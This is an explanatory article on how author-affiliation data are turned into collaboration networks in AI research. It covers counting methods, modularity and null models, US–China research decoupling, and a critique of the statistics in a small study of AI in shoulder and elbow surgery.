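# Fragmented collaboration between institutions in AI research, and whether regional concentration biases the findings

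## How author affiliations become a map of collaboration

Most research papers on artificial intelligence (AI) come from a few regions, and most of their authors work with colleagues in their own country. Many of these papers test AI on something local, such as the patients of one hospital or the students of one university, so the results may not hold in other regions.

East Asia and the Pacific, Europe and Central Asia, South Asia, and North America together account for roughly nine-tenths of the 2024 AI papers with a known location, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. In every subfield, at most about 40% of the papers from 2020 to 2024 have authors in more than one country.

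A finding has external validity when it holds for people, places or settings other than the ones the researchers studied. External validity always concerns a particular target, so a model that reads chest X-rays may work at a second hospital across town and fail at one abroad. The formal conditions for carrying a result from one population to another are called transportability.

Collaboration maps show who wrote papers with whom, but they do not measure external validity. Analysts' choices in drawing them can substantially change what they show.

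### From papers to institutions and countries

Mapping collaboration starts with a bibliographic database. Scopus and Web of Science are commercial, while OpenAlex, launched in 2022, is free. The analyst then needs a rule for what counts as an AI paper. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses the almost two million articles from 1990 to 2021 that OpenAlex files under "Artificial Intelligence". *Artificial intelligence in shoulder and elbow surgery* (Velasquez Garcia, Vismara and colleagues, 2025) covers a much smaller set, 119 of the 181 documents screened from a Scopus search.

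A database can omit most of a journal's papers. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, found 91 items from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in OpenAlex for 2020 to 2025, compared with 2,022 in Scopus.

The next step is to clean the names of affiliations, the institutions authors list on their papers, because authors spell and abbreviate them in different ways. Velasquez Garcia and colleagues harmonised the variants with scripts and then checked them by hand. Large databases use identifiers. OpenAlex matches the affiliation text to an open registry of research organisations, whereas Scopus keeps its own profiles, which institutions can edit.

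The boundaries of an institution are not always obvious. Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München has about 202,000 documents in Scopus under its main identifier, and about 239,000 when the units below it are included. If a university hospital has a separate identifier, a paper by the hospital and its university counts as a collaboration between two institutions.

Matching software also makes mistakes. A review of the database, *OpenAlex* (2025), shows a record in which the algorithm mixed an author's affiliation with institutions from the funding section and with a South Korean pharmaceutical company that had no apparent connection to the paper. An error like this can add a false international link to a map.

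Lovakov and Sterligov measured the overall effect of such problems by comparing 200 German institutions across 630 journals in OpenAlex and Scopus. They chose journals with nearly equal totals in both databases, so that any gap would come from the affiliations. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer institution–paper links than Scopus, yet the two databases ranked the institutions almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.993). Counts for single institutions can still differ widely. The University of Lübeck, for example, had 775 papers in OpenAlex and 1,414 in Scopus.

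*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) explains that OpenAlex normally copies the country from the institution's registry entry, but runs the address text through a geocoding service if it finds no matching institution. If neither method works, the paper has no location. Gallo and colleagues, for instance, dropped such papers.

Many publication records lack a country or a complete affiliation. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the AI publications of 2024, a jump it attributes to probable changes in the metadata. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (Hladchenko, 2026) reports that about 30% of authors each year have incomplete affiliations in OpenAlex. In Scopus, millions of records give an affiliation but no explicit country, according to *Red alert* (2025).

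The gaps in affiliation data are uneven. *Beyond openness* (2025) found affiliation text for only 68% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex, and an identified institution for only 44%. A map built from identified institutions therefore omits more than half of these articles, and probably many partnerships within China. The effect may be smaller at the country level, since Hladchenko got broadly comparable results from OpenAlex and Scopus after restricting OpenAlex to articles with at least one citation. But that comparison covered EU countries and their partners, so it does not show how much domestic Chinese work an AI map misses.

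Analysts also differ on whose affiliation counts. To measure output, Velasquez Garcia and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its first author. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* uses the last author, while Stanford HAI counts each paper once for every country listed on it. A paper with a first author in China and a last author in the United States therefore counts as Chinese under the first method, American under the second, and both under the third.

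### Linking institutions and counting the links

In a collaboration network, each node is an institution or a country, and a link joins two nodes that have a paper in common. A paper from a single institution adds no link. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, studied 1.28 million publications from 750 universities and found that almost 70% of the publications each came from only one of those universities.

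Suppose that three institutions, X, Y and Z, write one paper together. There are two common ways to count it:

- Full counting gives each institution one paper, and gives each of the links X–Y, X–Z and Y–Z a weight of 1.
- Fractional counting gives each institution a third of a paper, and gives each link a weight of 1/2.

The weight is 1/2, not 1/3, because X has only two partners on the paper. In general, a paper with n institutions gives each link a weight of 1/(n − 1), so each institution's links add up to 1 for that paper. Critics pointed out in their reply, *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* (2016), that other schemes exist. To measure output, NCSES's *Indicators 2026* (2026), the official US statistics on science, divides the credit for a paper equally among its authors, so if two authors are in one country and one is in another, the countries get 2/3 and 1/3.

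The counting method can affect whether a collaboration map shows national groups. When Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues mapped their 750 universities with full counting, they saw little grouping by country. With fractional counting, the universities fell largely into national groups. The difference came from 702 publications, 0.05% of the total, that each listed more than 20 universities and together produced 62% of all the links. Once the team removed them, the full-counting map also split by country.

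Fractional counting works well for identifying an institution's regular partners because it keeps one giant project from outweighing years of ordinary papers. However, *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) found no general consensus on which of the two methods to use for scoring countries and institutions.

Counts of joint papers also depend on the size of the countries. The National Science Board's *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023) ranks the United States and China as the most prolific pair in AI, with 13,631 joint articles from 2003 to 2022, but a high count is expected because they are also the two largest producers. The Board therefore adds an index of collaboration, which divides country y's share of country x's international co-authorships by y's share of all international co-authorships in the field. A value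 of 1 means that the two countries work together as often as expected from their totals. Slovakia and Czechia score 30.42, although their raw count of joint papers is very low.

Finally, analysts can count papers or pairs of authors. Li and colleagues did both. They found that international collaboration rose over time in most AI subfields when measured by papers, but mostly peaked between 2010 and 2014 and then fell when measured by author pairs, reaching 5% in machine learning for 2020 to 2024. They suspect that strained relations between the United States and China explain the fall. Some of it could also be because teams have grown. When a paper has one author in each of two countries, its only author pair crosses a border. A paper with nine authors in one country and one abroad still counts as international, but only 9 of its 45 author pairs cross a border.

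### Density, degree and modularity

Descriptions of these networks often use two measures, degree and density. Degree is the number of partners an institution has. Density is the number of linked pairs of institutions divided by the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n institutions. Neither measure accounts for groups of institutions within the network.

Modularity does. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, starts from the observation that few links between two groups prove little by themselves, since small groups would have few links anyway. What matters is whether there are fewer than chance would give. The formula is:

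Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j/2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

Here m is the number of links in the network, A_ij is 1 if institutions i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and k_i is the degree of i. The term k_i k_j/2m is the number of links expected between i and j if every institution kept its degree and the links fell at random. The factor δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 when i and j belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only pairs within a group. Dividing by the number of links turns the result into a fraction, which, as *Community detection in networks* (2016) notes, makes networks of different sizes easier to compare (small networks bring difficulties of their own).

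A Q of zero means the groups contain no more links than expected by chance. *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015) also gives an equivalent formula for calculating Q by hand. Each group's score is the share of all links that fall inside it, minus the square of its share of all link-ends, and Q is the sum of these scores.

The analyst can supply the groups, such as countries, or use an algorithm to search for the division with the highest Q. Velasquez Garcia and colleagues searched with the Louvain method. A high Q from a search shows that tight groups exist, but the analyst still has to check whether they follow national borders.

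### Six institutions and three papers

In a simple example, institutions A, B and C are in one country and D, E and F are in another. A, B and C write a paper together, D, E and F write a second, and C and D write a third. The papers create seven links: AB, AC, BC, DE, DF, EF and CD. Six institutions have 15 possible pairs, so the density is 7/15, or 0.47. C and D have a degree of 3 and the others a degree of 2.

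For modularity, use the two countries as the groups. Each country holds 3 of the 7 links, a share of 0.429. Each also holds 7 of the 14 link-ends, so chance would give it 0.5 squared, or 0.25, of the links. The difference is 0.179, and the two countries together give Q = 0.36. One link in seven crosses the border, where the formula expects 3.5, or half. (The formula lets chance pair an institution with itself. Of the 15 real pairs, 9 cross the border, so a blind draw would put 60% of the links there. In a network of hundreds the discrepancy rarely matters.)

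If all six institutions write one more paper together, the two counting methods give the results in the table. Here the formula uses link weights instead of ones and zeros.

| Papers | Counting | Share of link weight crossing the border | Modularity by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, DEF, CD | Full | 14% | 0.36 |
| ABC, DEF, CD | Fractional | 25% | 0.25 |
| The same, plus ABCDEF | Full | 45% | 0.05 |
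| The same, plus ABCDEF | Fractional | 40% | 0.10 |

The extra paper raises the density from 0.47 to 1 because every pair now has a link. Under full counting, it also removes most of the national pattern. Fractional counting reduces this effect, as it did for the 750 universities. Without the extra paper, however, fractional counting makes cross-border collaboration look more common, because the two-institution paper CD gains weight relative to the others. The effect of fractional counting depends on whether the large papers are domestic or international.

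### Concentration, clustering and fragmentation

The example separates three things that people often confuse when discussing AI research. Regional concentration means that a few countries or regions produce most of the research. Regional clustering means that institutions write papers mostly with others in their own country or region. Fragmentation means that the network splits into groups with few links between them, whatever those groups have in common.

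In the original example, the two countries contribute equally, so there is no concentration, but the network is clustered and fragmented. The paper by all six institutions ends the fragmentation because it links every institution to every other. A little clustering remains because pairs within a country still share more papers than pairs across the border.

Collaboration can also fragment along lines other than national borders. If the three original papers stayed the same but A, D and E were in one country and B, C and F in the other, the same two tight groups would remain, perhaps because one works on imaging and the other on surgery. But five of the seven links would cross the border, and modularity by country would fall to −0.21.

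Collaboration can also look clustered when research is concentrated in one country, even if institutions choose partners at random. If institutions in one country hold 80% of the link-ends and those in another hold 20%, chance alone would put 68% of links within a country, 64% in the first and 4% in the second. Institutions in a field where two-thirds of links are domestic may therefore have no preference for domestic partners. To check, analysts compare the observed links with a null model, a randomised network that keeps the basic totals.

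Concentration can also be invisible on the map. If A, B and C each wrote thirty more papers alone, their country would contribute to 92 of the 93 papers in the field, but the links, density and modularity would not change.

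## Where AI research clusters by country and region

Together, China and the United States produce much of the world's AI research and an even larger share of the most prominent work. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of 2024 AI publications to China and 7.3% to the United States. Among publications with a known country, the shares are 29% and 12%, compared with 18% for Europe and 12% for India. These figures cover only English-language publications, so China's actual share is probably higher.

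| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications with a known country, 2024 | 29% | 12% |
| The 100 most-cited AI publications, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Authors at the NeurIPS conference, 2025 | 41% | 34% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (95 in total) | 30 | 50 |

The figures for publications and models come from Stanford HAI. The conference figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025. Carnegie traced the careers of more than 10,000 of those authors. In 2022, 27% of the authors worked in China and 46% in the United States.

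NeurIPS mostly publishes technical research, so these shares may not hold for applied AI, such as a hospital's test of a diagnostic tool. Even within the two countries, the leading work comes from a few places. AI World, which maps the AI field, lists Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. KrASIA reported that, by AI World's count, Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation at NeurIPS 2025, followed by Google.

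An affiliation shows where authors work, not where they trained. In Carnegie's sample, 57% of the authors earned their first degree in China, but only 41% work there. For every American-trained researcher working in China, about 30 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States. If two Chinese-trained researchers write a paper together in California, it appears as purely American on a collaboration map. The Chinese and American research communities therefore have more in common than their affiliations suggest.

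This may change as more researchers stay in China. The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work there rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Few Chinese researchers already in the United States seem to leave. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions six years later and 10 had moved to Chinese ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But Stanford HAI estimates that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

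### Comparing countries of different sizes

Counting joint papers can give a misleading picture of how closely countries work together, because some countries collaborate internationally far more than others. Gallo and colleagues give the example of France, which wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia in 2021. Italy had 3,630 international co-authorships that year and Tunisia had 352, so France accounted for about 5% of Italy's total and almost 15% of Tunisia's.

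The index of collaboration, the National Science Board's adjustment for country size, is a simple correction. NCSES's *AI index of collaboration, by region, country, or economy pairs* (2023) gives the formula:

IC_xy = (C_xy / C_x) / (C_y / C_w)

Here C_xy is the number of publications that countries x and y wrote together, C_x and C_y are their total international co-authorships, and C_w is the total for the whole field. In the example, France is country y in both pairs, so C_y / C_w is the same and cancels. The index for Tunisia and France is therefore 2.7 times the index for Italy and France (14.8% divided by 5.5%).

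The index is easy to calculate, but NCSES combines all the papers from 2003 to 2022, which hides any change over time. The index also does not show whether a high value could be due to chance. For example, if two small countries would be expected to share half a paper, two joint papers give them an index of 4.

### The null model

Gallo and colleagues deal with both problems by building a separate network for each year and comparing it with random networks. Each link joins two countries and is weighted by the number of papers their researchers wrote together that year. The data cover 1,992,760 AI papers and 1,239,696 other papers that cite them.

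The null model keeps two totals for each country: its number of partner countries (its degree) and its number of co-authorships (its strength). It is the probability distribution over networks that matches these totals on average and otherwise has the highest possible entropy, meaning that it adds as little structure as possible beyond them. A country's totals can therefore be somewhat higher or lower in any one random network.

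In the model, each country i has a number x_i, which mainly controls how many partners it has, and a number y_i, which mainly controls how many papers it shares with them. For a pair of countries i and j, let a be the product of their two x values and b the product of their two y values. The probability that the pair has any joint papers is:

p_ij = ab / (1 − b + ab)

Once they have one joint paper, the probability of each further paper is b. The team solved for the x and y values that reproduce the real totals, then drew 500 random networks for each year. They scored each pair of countries as follows:

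z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

The expected number and the standard deviation come from the random networks. A z of 0 means two countries work together as often as expected from their totals. The team calls a tie significant if its average z from 2017 to 2021 is above 2.

This test is demanding for large countries. Because each further paper depends on a fixed probability, the standard deviation of the random weights is about as large as their average. If the model predicts 100 joint papers, a pair needs about 300 to reach a z of 2, while a pair with no joint papers gets a z of only about −1. Two countries can therefore write many more papers together than the model predicts without the tie being statistically significant.

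### Significant ties from 2017 to 2021

The United States had significant ties with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had significant ties with 17, mostly neighbours or countries it has historical connections with, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The 17 include Hong Kong, which was counted separately. China and the United States had similar numbers of international collaborations, so the gap is not due to a difference in volume.

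The tie between the United States and China was not significant, and the two countries wrote fewer papers together than the null model predicts.

South American countries, former Soviet republics, Balkan countries and Arab countries also formed tight groups. The European Union, which in this data still includes the United Kingdom, had more international collaborations than either China or the United States but did not form a tight group. The United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and France had significant ties with smaller neighbours but no significant ties with one another.

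Gallo and colleagues conclude that European AI research lacks internal integration, but the threshold makes this conclusion less certain. Germany is a large part of the pool from which France would draw partners at random, so the two countries would need about three times an already high number of joint papers to meet the threshold. Tunisia can meet the same threshold with a few dozen.

The network also leaves out papers whose authors are all in one country. Two countries could therefore have the same set of significant ties even if researchers in one wrote 90% of their papers without foreign co-authors and researchers in the other wrote 40%. The results show which foreign partners a country favours, but not how much its researchers favour one another.

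### Countries between the two poles

The team also tracked how ties changed from 2000 to 2021. They scored citations between each pair of countries the same way they scored joint papers. They then smoothed each pair's scores over time, rescaled them so that only the direction of change mattered, and grouped pairs with similar trends.

Most pairs of large producers, including the United States and China, moved apart on both measures. Among the 30 most productive countries, the United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. Many others moved closer to China, and some of these, including India and South Korea, also moved away from the United States. Six countries moved closer to both the United States and China: France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel.

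These changes don't show how strong the ties were. India moved away from the United States over the period, but the two still had a significant tie at the end.

The team repeated the analysis with two other null models. One corrects for random variation in each country's totals, and the other repeatedly swaps partners between pairs of joint papers, which keeps every country's total exactly the same. The table shows which pole each country moved towards under each of the three models.

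| Countries | Main model | Variance-corrected model | Swapping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | US | US | US |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | China | China | China |
| France, Netherlands, Israel | Both | Both | One only |
| Italy, Canada, Japan | Both | Both | Neither |
| Spain | China | China | Neither |
| Australia | China | Both | Neither |

The growing distance between the United States and China appears under all three models, as do the leanings of the United Kingdom, Germany and the four countries in the second row. The evidence for bridge countries is weaker, since no country moved closer to both poles under the swapping model. Gallo and colleagues trust this model less because links with many papers rarely swap, so the networks may not become fully random. Their objection is reasonable, but the finding of bridge countries still depends on the choice of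 null model.

### Why joint papers can rise while z falls

Other sources describe the relationship between the United States and China very differently. According to the East Asia Forum (2025), their AI research partnership is the largest in the world and has grown roughly fourfold since 2010. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises an analysis of papers from 2000 to 2024 by the research technology company Digital Science, which found that China is the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

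These findings are consistent with the falling z-scores. Gallo and colleagues also found that joint papers between the two countries have increased steadily since the 1990s, and that no other pair has had more since 2008. But the number the null model predicts rose faster, because both countries greatly increased their collaborations with the rest of the world.

Suppose, for example, that the model predicts 100 joint papers in one year and 400 in a later year, while the real number rises from 80 to 200. Joint papers have more than doubled, but they have fallen from 80% of the expected number to 50%. If the standard deviations are close to the expected numbers, z falls from −0.2 to −0.5.

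Similarly, China can be the United Kingdom's largest partner by count because China is very large, even as the two countries work together less than their totals predict.

### After 2021

The papers of Gallo and colleagues end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before many of the recent political disputes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover later years, with 1.4 million Web of Science publications from 2000 to 2025. They divide the period into four phases:

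- From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with a single centre.
- From 2010 to 2016, China rose and a second centre emerged.
- From 2017 to 2021, collaboration peaked despite political strain.
- From 2022 to 2025, the network split in two.

They also found that China publishes the most papers, while the United States has more influence over the structure of the network. This fits the earlier finding that the United States had significant ties with far more countries.

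The studies seem to disagree about when the United States and China began to split, mostly because they use different baselines. Gallo and colleagues found the two countries moving apart from the 2000s onwards, relative to their size, but collaboration itself has declined only recently. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that, in Zhang's data, the partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and the share of joint publications has been falling in recent years.

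The decline in US–China collaboration extends beyond AI. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tracks more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published in The Strategist, reports that US–China collaboration in this data also peaked in 2019, although the United States is still China's largest research partner. Across all fields, Clarivate found that US–China collaboration has declined since 2019, while China's links with the EU have strengthened and may soon surpass its links with the United States.

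Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) describes a more recent study, by the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University, of 118,000 AI papers from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. About 60% of the papers involved more than one institution, and the figure for international collaboration was 29.9%. If 29.9% is a share of all papers, about half of the collaborations between institutions crossed a border. If it is a share of those collaborations only, about 18% of all papers were international. On either reading, most AI papers come from a single country, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that at most about 40% of conference papers in any subfield are international.

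The same study found that research in mainland China is the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. Some of the distance between the two countries may therefore reflect differences in what their researchers study.

### Political causes

The 2019 peak came soon after the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Its official purpose was to counter economic espionage, but it mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage, as The Wire China notes. The timing suggests that politics played a part, but the COVID-19 pandemic also began soon after the peak and disrupted travel between the two countries.

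Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested political attitudes more directly in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*. They showed people in the United States research proposals that were identical except for whether a key collaborator worked in China or Germany. Among 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28% unconditionally supported the version with China and 68% the version with Germany, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*. Scientists also favoured the German version, including those who had previously worked with researchers in China.

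The proposals were about batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science, so the experiment did not test AI directly. It also measured what people said they would support, and some might act differently when choosing their own partners.

AI researchers describe a similar caution. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about even giving talks at Chinese universities. Ren had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the United States and China. That impression does not match the publication counts, but papers appear months or years after a collaboration starts, so the counts may not yet reflect a recent decline.

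A dispute over NeurIPS in March 2026 shows how quickly relations can worsen. On March 23, the organisers published a handbook that linked to a broad database of entities under US sanctions, which implied that companies such as Huawei could not submit papers. They reversed the decision four days later and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with their legal team. By then, Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists.

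American restrictions have also tightened. In July 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US research funder, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted Chinese entities and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) describes the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions.

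Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA money for bilateral projects with China. A proposed US rule would in effect extend this ban to all federal agencies, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describes reporting by the Washington Post. As of August, the rule was due to take effect in December 2026.

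These measures are too recent to explain any of the publication figures above, and the China Initiative cannot explain why the two countries began to move apart in the 2000s. The growth of Chinese research is a likely reason, since it gave scientists in China more potential partners at home and elsewhere. Political tension probably sped up the separation later. The loss may be considerable, since *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* reports that joint papers tend to have more impact.

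### Universities and companies

AI research also divides by sector. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to label each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. In a check of 100 papers, 93% of the labels were correct.

Their Normalized Collaboration Index divides the observed share of mixed papers by the share expected if authors formed teams at random. A team of k authors is mixed unless everyone comes from the same sector, so the expected share for teams of that size is:

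P(k) = 1 − p_A^k − p_I^k

Here p_A and p_I are the shares of academic and industry authors. The paper's totals imply that about 72% of authors are academic. A random team of five would then include both academic and industry authors 81% of the time. If 20% of five-author papers include both, the index is 0.20/0.81, or 0.25.

The monthly index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37. About a third of the papers had no clear affiliation, so the researchers checked 50 of these by hand for each year and used the results to assign the rest. This raised the usual range to between 0.33 and 0.47, still far below 1.

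A low value is not surprising, however, because the baseline treats every author as free to work with any other. Most teams form within a laboratory or among people who already know one another, so they would score below 1 even if universities and companies were not reluctant to work together. Gallo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only papers with authors in more than one country.

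The index's trend is more informative than its level. Mixed papers became more numerous, but so did papers of every kind, and the index did not rise overall. Of the three subfields studied, only human–computer interaction showed a significant increase, and it started from a low level. Its median of 0.21 was below those of machine learning (0.27) and computational linguistics (0.29).

In December 2025, the index suddenly fell to 0.006. Only 12 of more than 3,000 papers that month had the mixed label, when a normal share of 15% to 25% would have given at least 450. The drop is a data artefact, which Maganur and Kejriwal attribute to incomplete data for the final month and exclude from their analysis of trends.

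Divisions between sectors also overlap with divisions between countries. Stanford HAI found that industry produced about a quarter of American AI publications in 2024 but 18% of Chinese ones, while government institutions produced a quarter of the Chinese publications. On a country map, a gap between American companies and Chinese public institutes would look like a gap between the two countries, even if it were partly caused by the type of institution.

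## What a sparse, clustered network in an applied field shows

Many collaboration maps in applied AI cover a single use, such as one branch of medicine, and are far smaller than the global maps. The researchers who make them often treat missing links as a weakness of the research. A typical example is the study of AI in shoulder and elbow surgery by Velasquez Garcia and colleagues, which covers 119 papers listing 260 affiliations. These affiliations share 1,010 links, only 3% of those possible (a density of 0.03), and the modularity of 0.81 suggests tight groups with few links between them. By first author, 48% of the papers are from the United States, 12% from South Korea and 8% from China.

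Velasquez Garcia and colleagues conclude that many groups work in relative isolation. They recommend more international and interdisciplinary collaboration, partly because larger and more varied datasets could produce algorithms that work for more patients. The recommendation may be right, but some of the figures supporting it are wrong, and others would be similar in most small fields.

### Checking the arithmetic

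The density is correct. The 260 institutions form 260 × 259 / 2 = 33,670 possible pairs, and 1,010 links are 3.0% of them.

The study reports an average of 5.2 partners, which is wrong. Each link has two ends, so the average is 2 × 1,010 / 260 = 7.8. An average of 5.2 would require 676 links and a density of 0.02. The study also gives 5.2 as the number of authors per article (623 distinct authors divided by 119 papers), so someone probably copied it into the wrong row.

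The regressions have larger problems. Velasquez Garcia and colleagues used an institution's number of partners to predict its number of papers. They report five more papers for each extra partner and an R² of 1.0, which means that partners explain all the variation in papers. Two institutions that differ by three partners would then differ by 15 papers, but the most productive institution, the Mayo Clinic, has only 13. All 260 institutions would therefore have to be within two partners of each other. That is very unlikely, because an institution whose only paper has two affiliations has one partner, while an institution whose only paper has seven affiliations has six.

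The team also used the number of partners to predict citations per article, and reports an R² of 0.77 with a p-value of 0.002. In a regression with one predictor, R² and the number of data points n determine the p-value through this formula:

t² = R²(n − 2) / (1 − R²)

With 260 institutions, t would be about 29 and the p-value far below 0.001, whereas a p-value of 0.002 requires about nine data points. The regression therefore seems to cover nine institutions, or nine of something else, such as years, rather than the whole network. The citation counts are also fragile, because one article on fractures of the upper arm received 310 of the 1,519 citations.

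Even a correct regression would not show that partnerships make institutions more productive, because each joint paper counts toward both an institution's output and its partnerships. Broader teams also don't always receive more citations. *Deciphering Scientific Collaboration in Biomedical LLM Research* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,674 biomedical papers on large language models and found that those with authors from a wider mix of institutions or countries did not have significantly more citations. Such papers did have significantly more citations in two comparison groups of almost 100,000 papers each, one on machine learning and one on other biomedical research.

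### Why density falls as a field grows

A density of 0.03 can't be judged low without considering the size of the network, because density equals the average degree divided by n − 1, where n is the number of institutions. If institutions keep the same number of partners while the field doubles in size, the density roughly halves.

Two other studies of AI in medicine help show this. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) mapped 79 universities with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. *Applications of artificial intelligence in traditional Chinese medicine tongue diagnosis* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mapped research on software that analyses images of the tongue, using Web of Science for one map and the Chinese database CNKI for another. The average degrees in the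 table are calculated from the numbers of institutions and links.

| Network | Institutions | Links | Average degree | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in biomedicine | 5,804 | 24,544 | 8.5 | 0.0015 |
| Shoulder and elbow surgery | 260 | 1,010 | 7.8 | 0.030 |
| NIH-funded universities | 79 | 191 | 4.8 | 0.062 |
| Tongue diagnosis, Web of Science | 177 | 346 | 3.9 | 0.022 |
| Tongue diagnosis, CNKI | 189 | 179 | 1.9 | 0.010 |

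Institutions in the biomedical network have the most partners on average, but the network has the lowest density, one-twentieth of that in shoulder and elbow surgery. Its best-connected institution, Stanford University, has 297 partners, about 5% of those available. If every institution had that many, the density would be only about 0.05.

The same thing happens within a single field over time. Density fell over the years in the network of individual researchers studied in *The structure of segregation in co-authorship networks* (2022), even though the average researcher gained partners. The finding that 97% of possible partnerships in shoulder and elbow surgery do not exist is therefore weak evidence of isolation. The average institution in that network would need 26 partners to reach a density of 0.10.

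Density is also a poor target for policy, since one paper listing every institution would raise it to 1.

### Why small fields look divided into groups

High modularity partly follows from how the links are formed. A paper with k affiliations adds k(k − 1)/2 links, so one with ten affiliations adds 45. In the data of Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues, the paper with the most universities had 151 and added 11,325 links. Each paper therefore forms a fully connected cluster before anyone searches for groups.

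Suppose that the 119 surgery papers all had the same number of affiliations and that no affiliation appeared on two papers. Each paper would hold 1/119 of the links and 1/119 of the link-ends, so the modularity would be:

Q = 119 × (1/119 − 1/119²) = 1 − 1/119 = 0.99

The score would be almost as high as possible, but only because no institution had published twice.

Far fewer papers could produce the study's other figures. If 29 papers had nine affiliations each and shared none, the network would have 261 affiliations, 1,044 links and a density of 0.031, almost the same as in shoulder and elbow surgery. The other 90 papers could come from single institutions or repeat existing partnerships without adding a link. This hypothetical network would have a modularity of 0.97. The real network is less divided, at 0.81, so some institutions publish with more than one group.

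Modularity also depends on how much papers vary in size, so networks with the same degree of isolation can have very high or very low scores. For example, a network could consist of 20 papers that share no affiliations, one with 20 affiliations and 19 with two each. No institution works with anyone outside its own paper, but the large paper accounts for 190 of the 209 links, and the modularity is only 0.17. Fractional counting, which gives each link from a large paper less weight, raises it to 0.86.

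Algorithms that search for groups can also find high-scoring divisions that arise by chance. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that even random networks have modularity, because chance leaves some nodes more closely linked than others. In *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks*, Arthur (2019) built artificial networks with four known groups and then rewired a growing share of the connections at random. The modularity of the original groups fell steadily, but the algorithms kept finding divisions with high modularity.

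Arthur also compared five methods on a real network of scientists and their papers. Every method found groups with a modularity above 0.8, but the groups had different members. Agreement between some pairs of methods was only 0.67, where 1 means identical groups.

Arthur's null model would be a fairer baseline. It keeps the papers, randomizes who appears on each and then builds the links, so the random network also contains clusters created by single papers. An analyst could generate many such networks from the 119 surgery papers, search each for groups and check how far 0.81 exceeds the usual result. Velasquez Garcia and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 0.81 reflects a real preference for certain partners.

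### Clusters do not always follow borders

Velasquez Garcia and colleagues interpret their clusters as largely geographic and conclude that regional proximity drives collaboration. Their map of countries shows dense links within Europe and within Asia. But only one of the four clusters they describe on the map of institutions lies within a single country, the United States. It contains the Mayo Clinic, the Hospital for Special Surgery, the Cleveland Clinic and Westchester Medical Center. Another combines two American institutions with a sports clinic near Bordeaux, and a third includes the University of Manitoba in Canada. The last extends across the United Kingdom, India and the United States.

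The map also lists the Mayo Clinic and its Jacksonville campus as separate institutions in different clusters. It does the same with the Hospital for Special Surgery and its Florida branch. Some of the gaps between clusters are therefore gaps within a single organisation.

Clusters can also form when every institution is in the same country. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a language model to find AI projects among 58,746 projects that the NIH funded in 2025, and mapped the universities. The 79 universities split into nine separate parts. The Louvain algorithm divided the largest part, which had 48 universities, into six groups.

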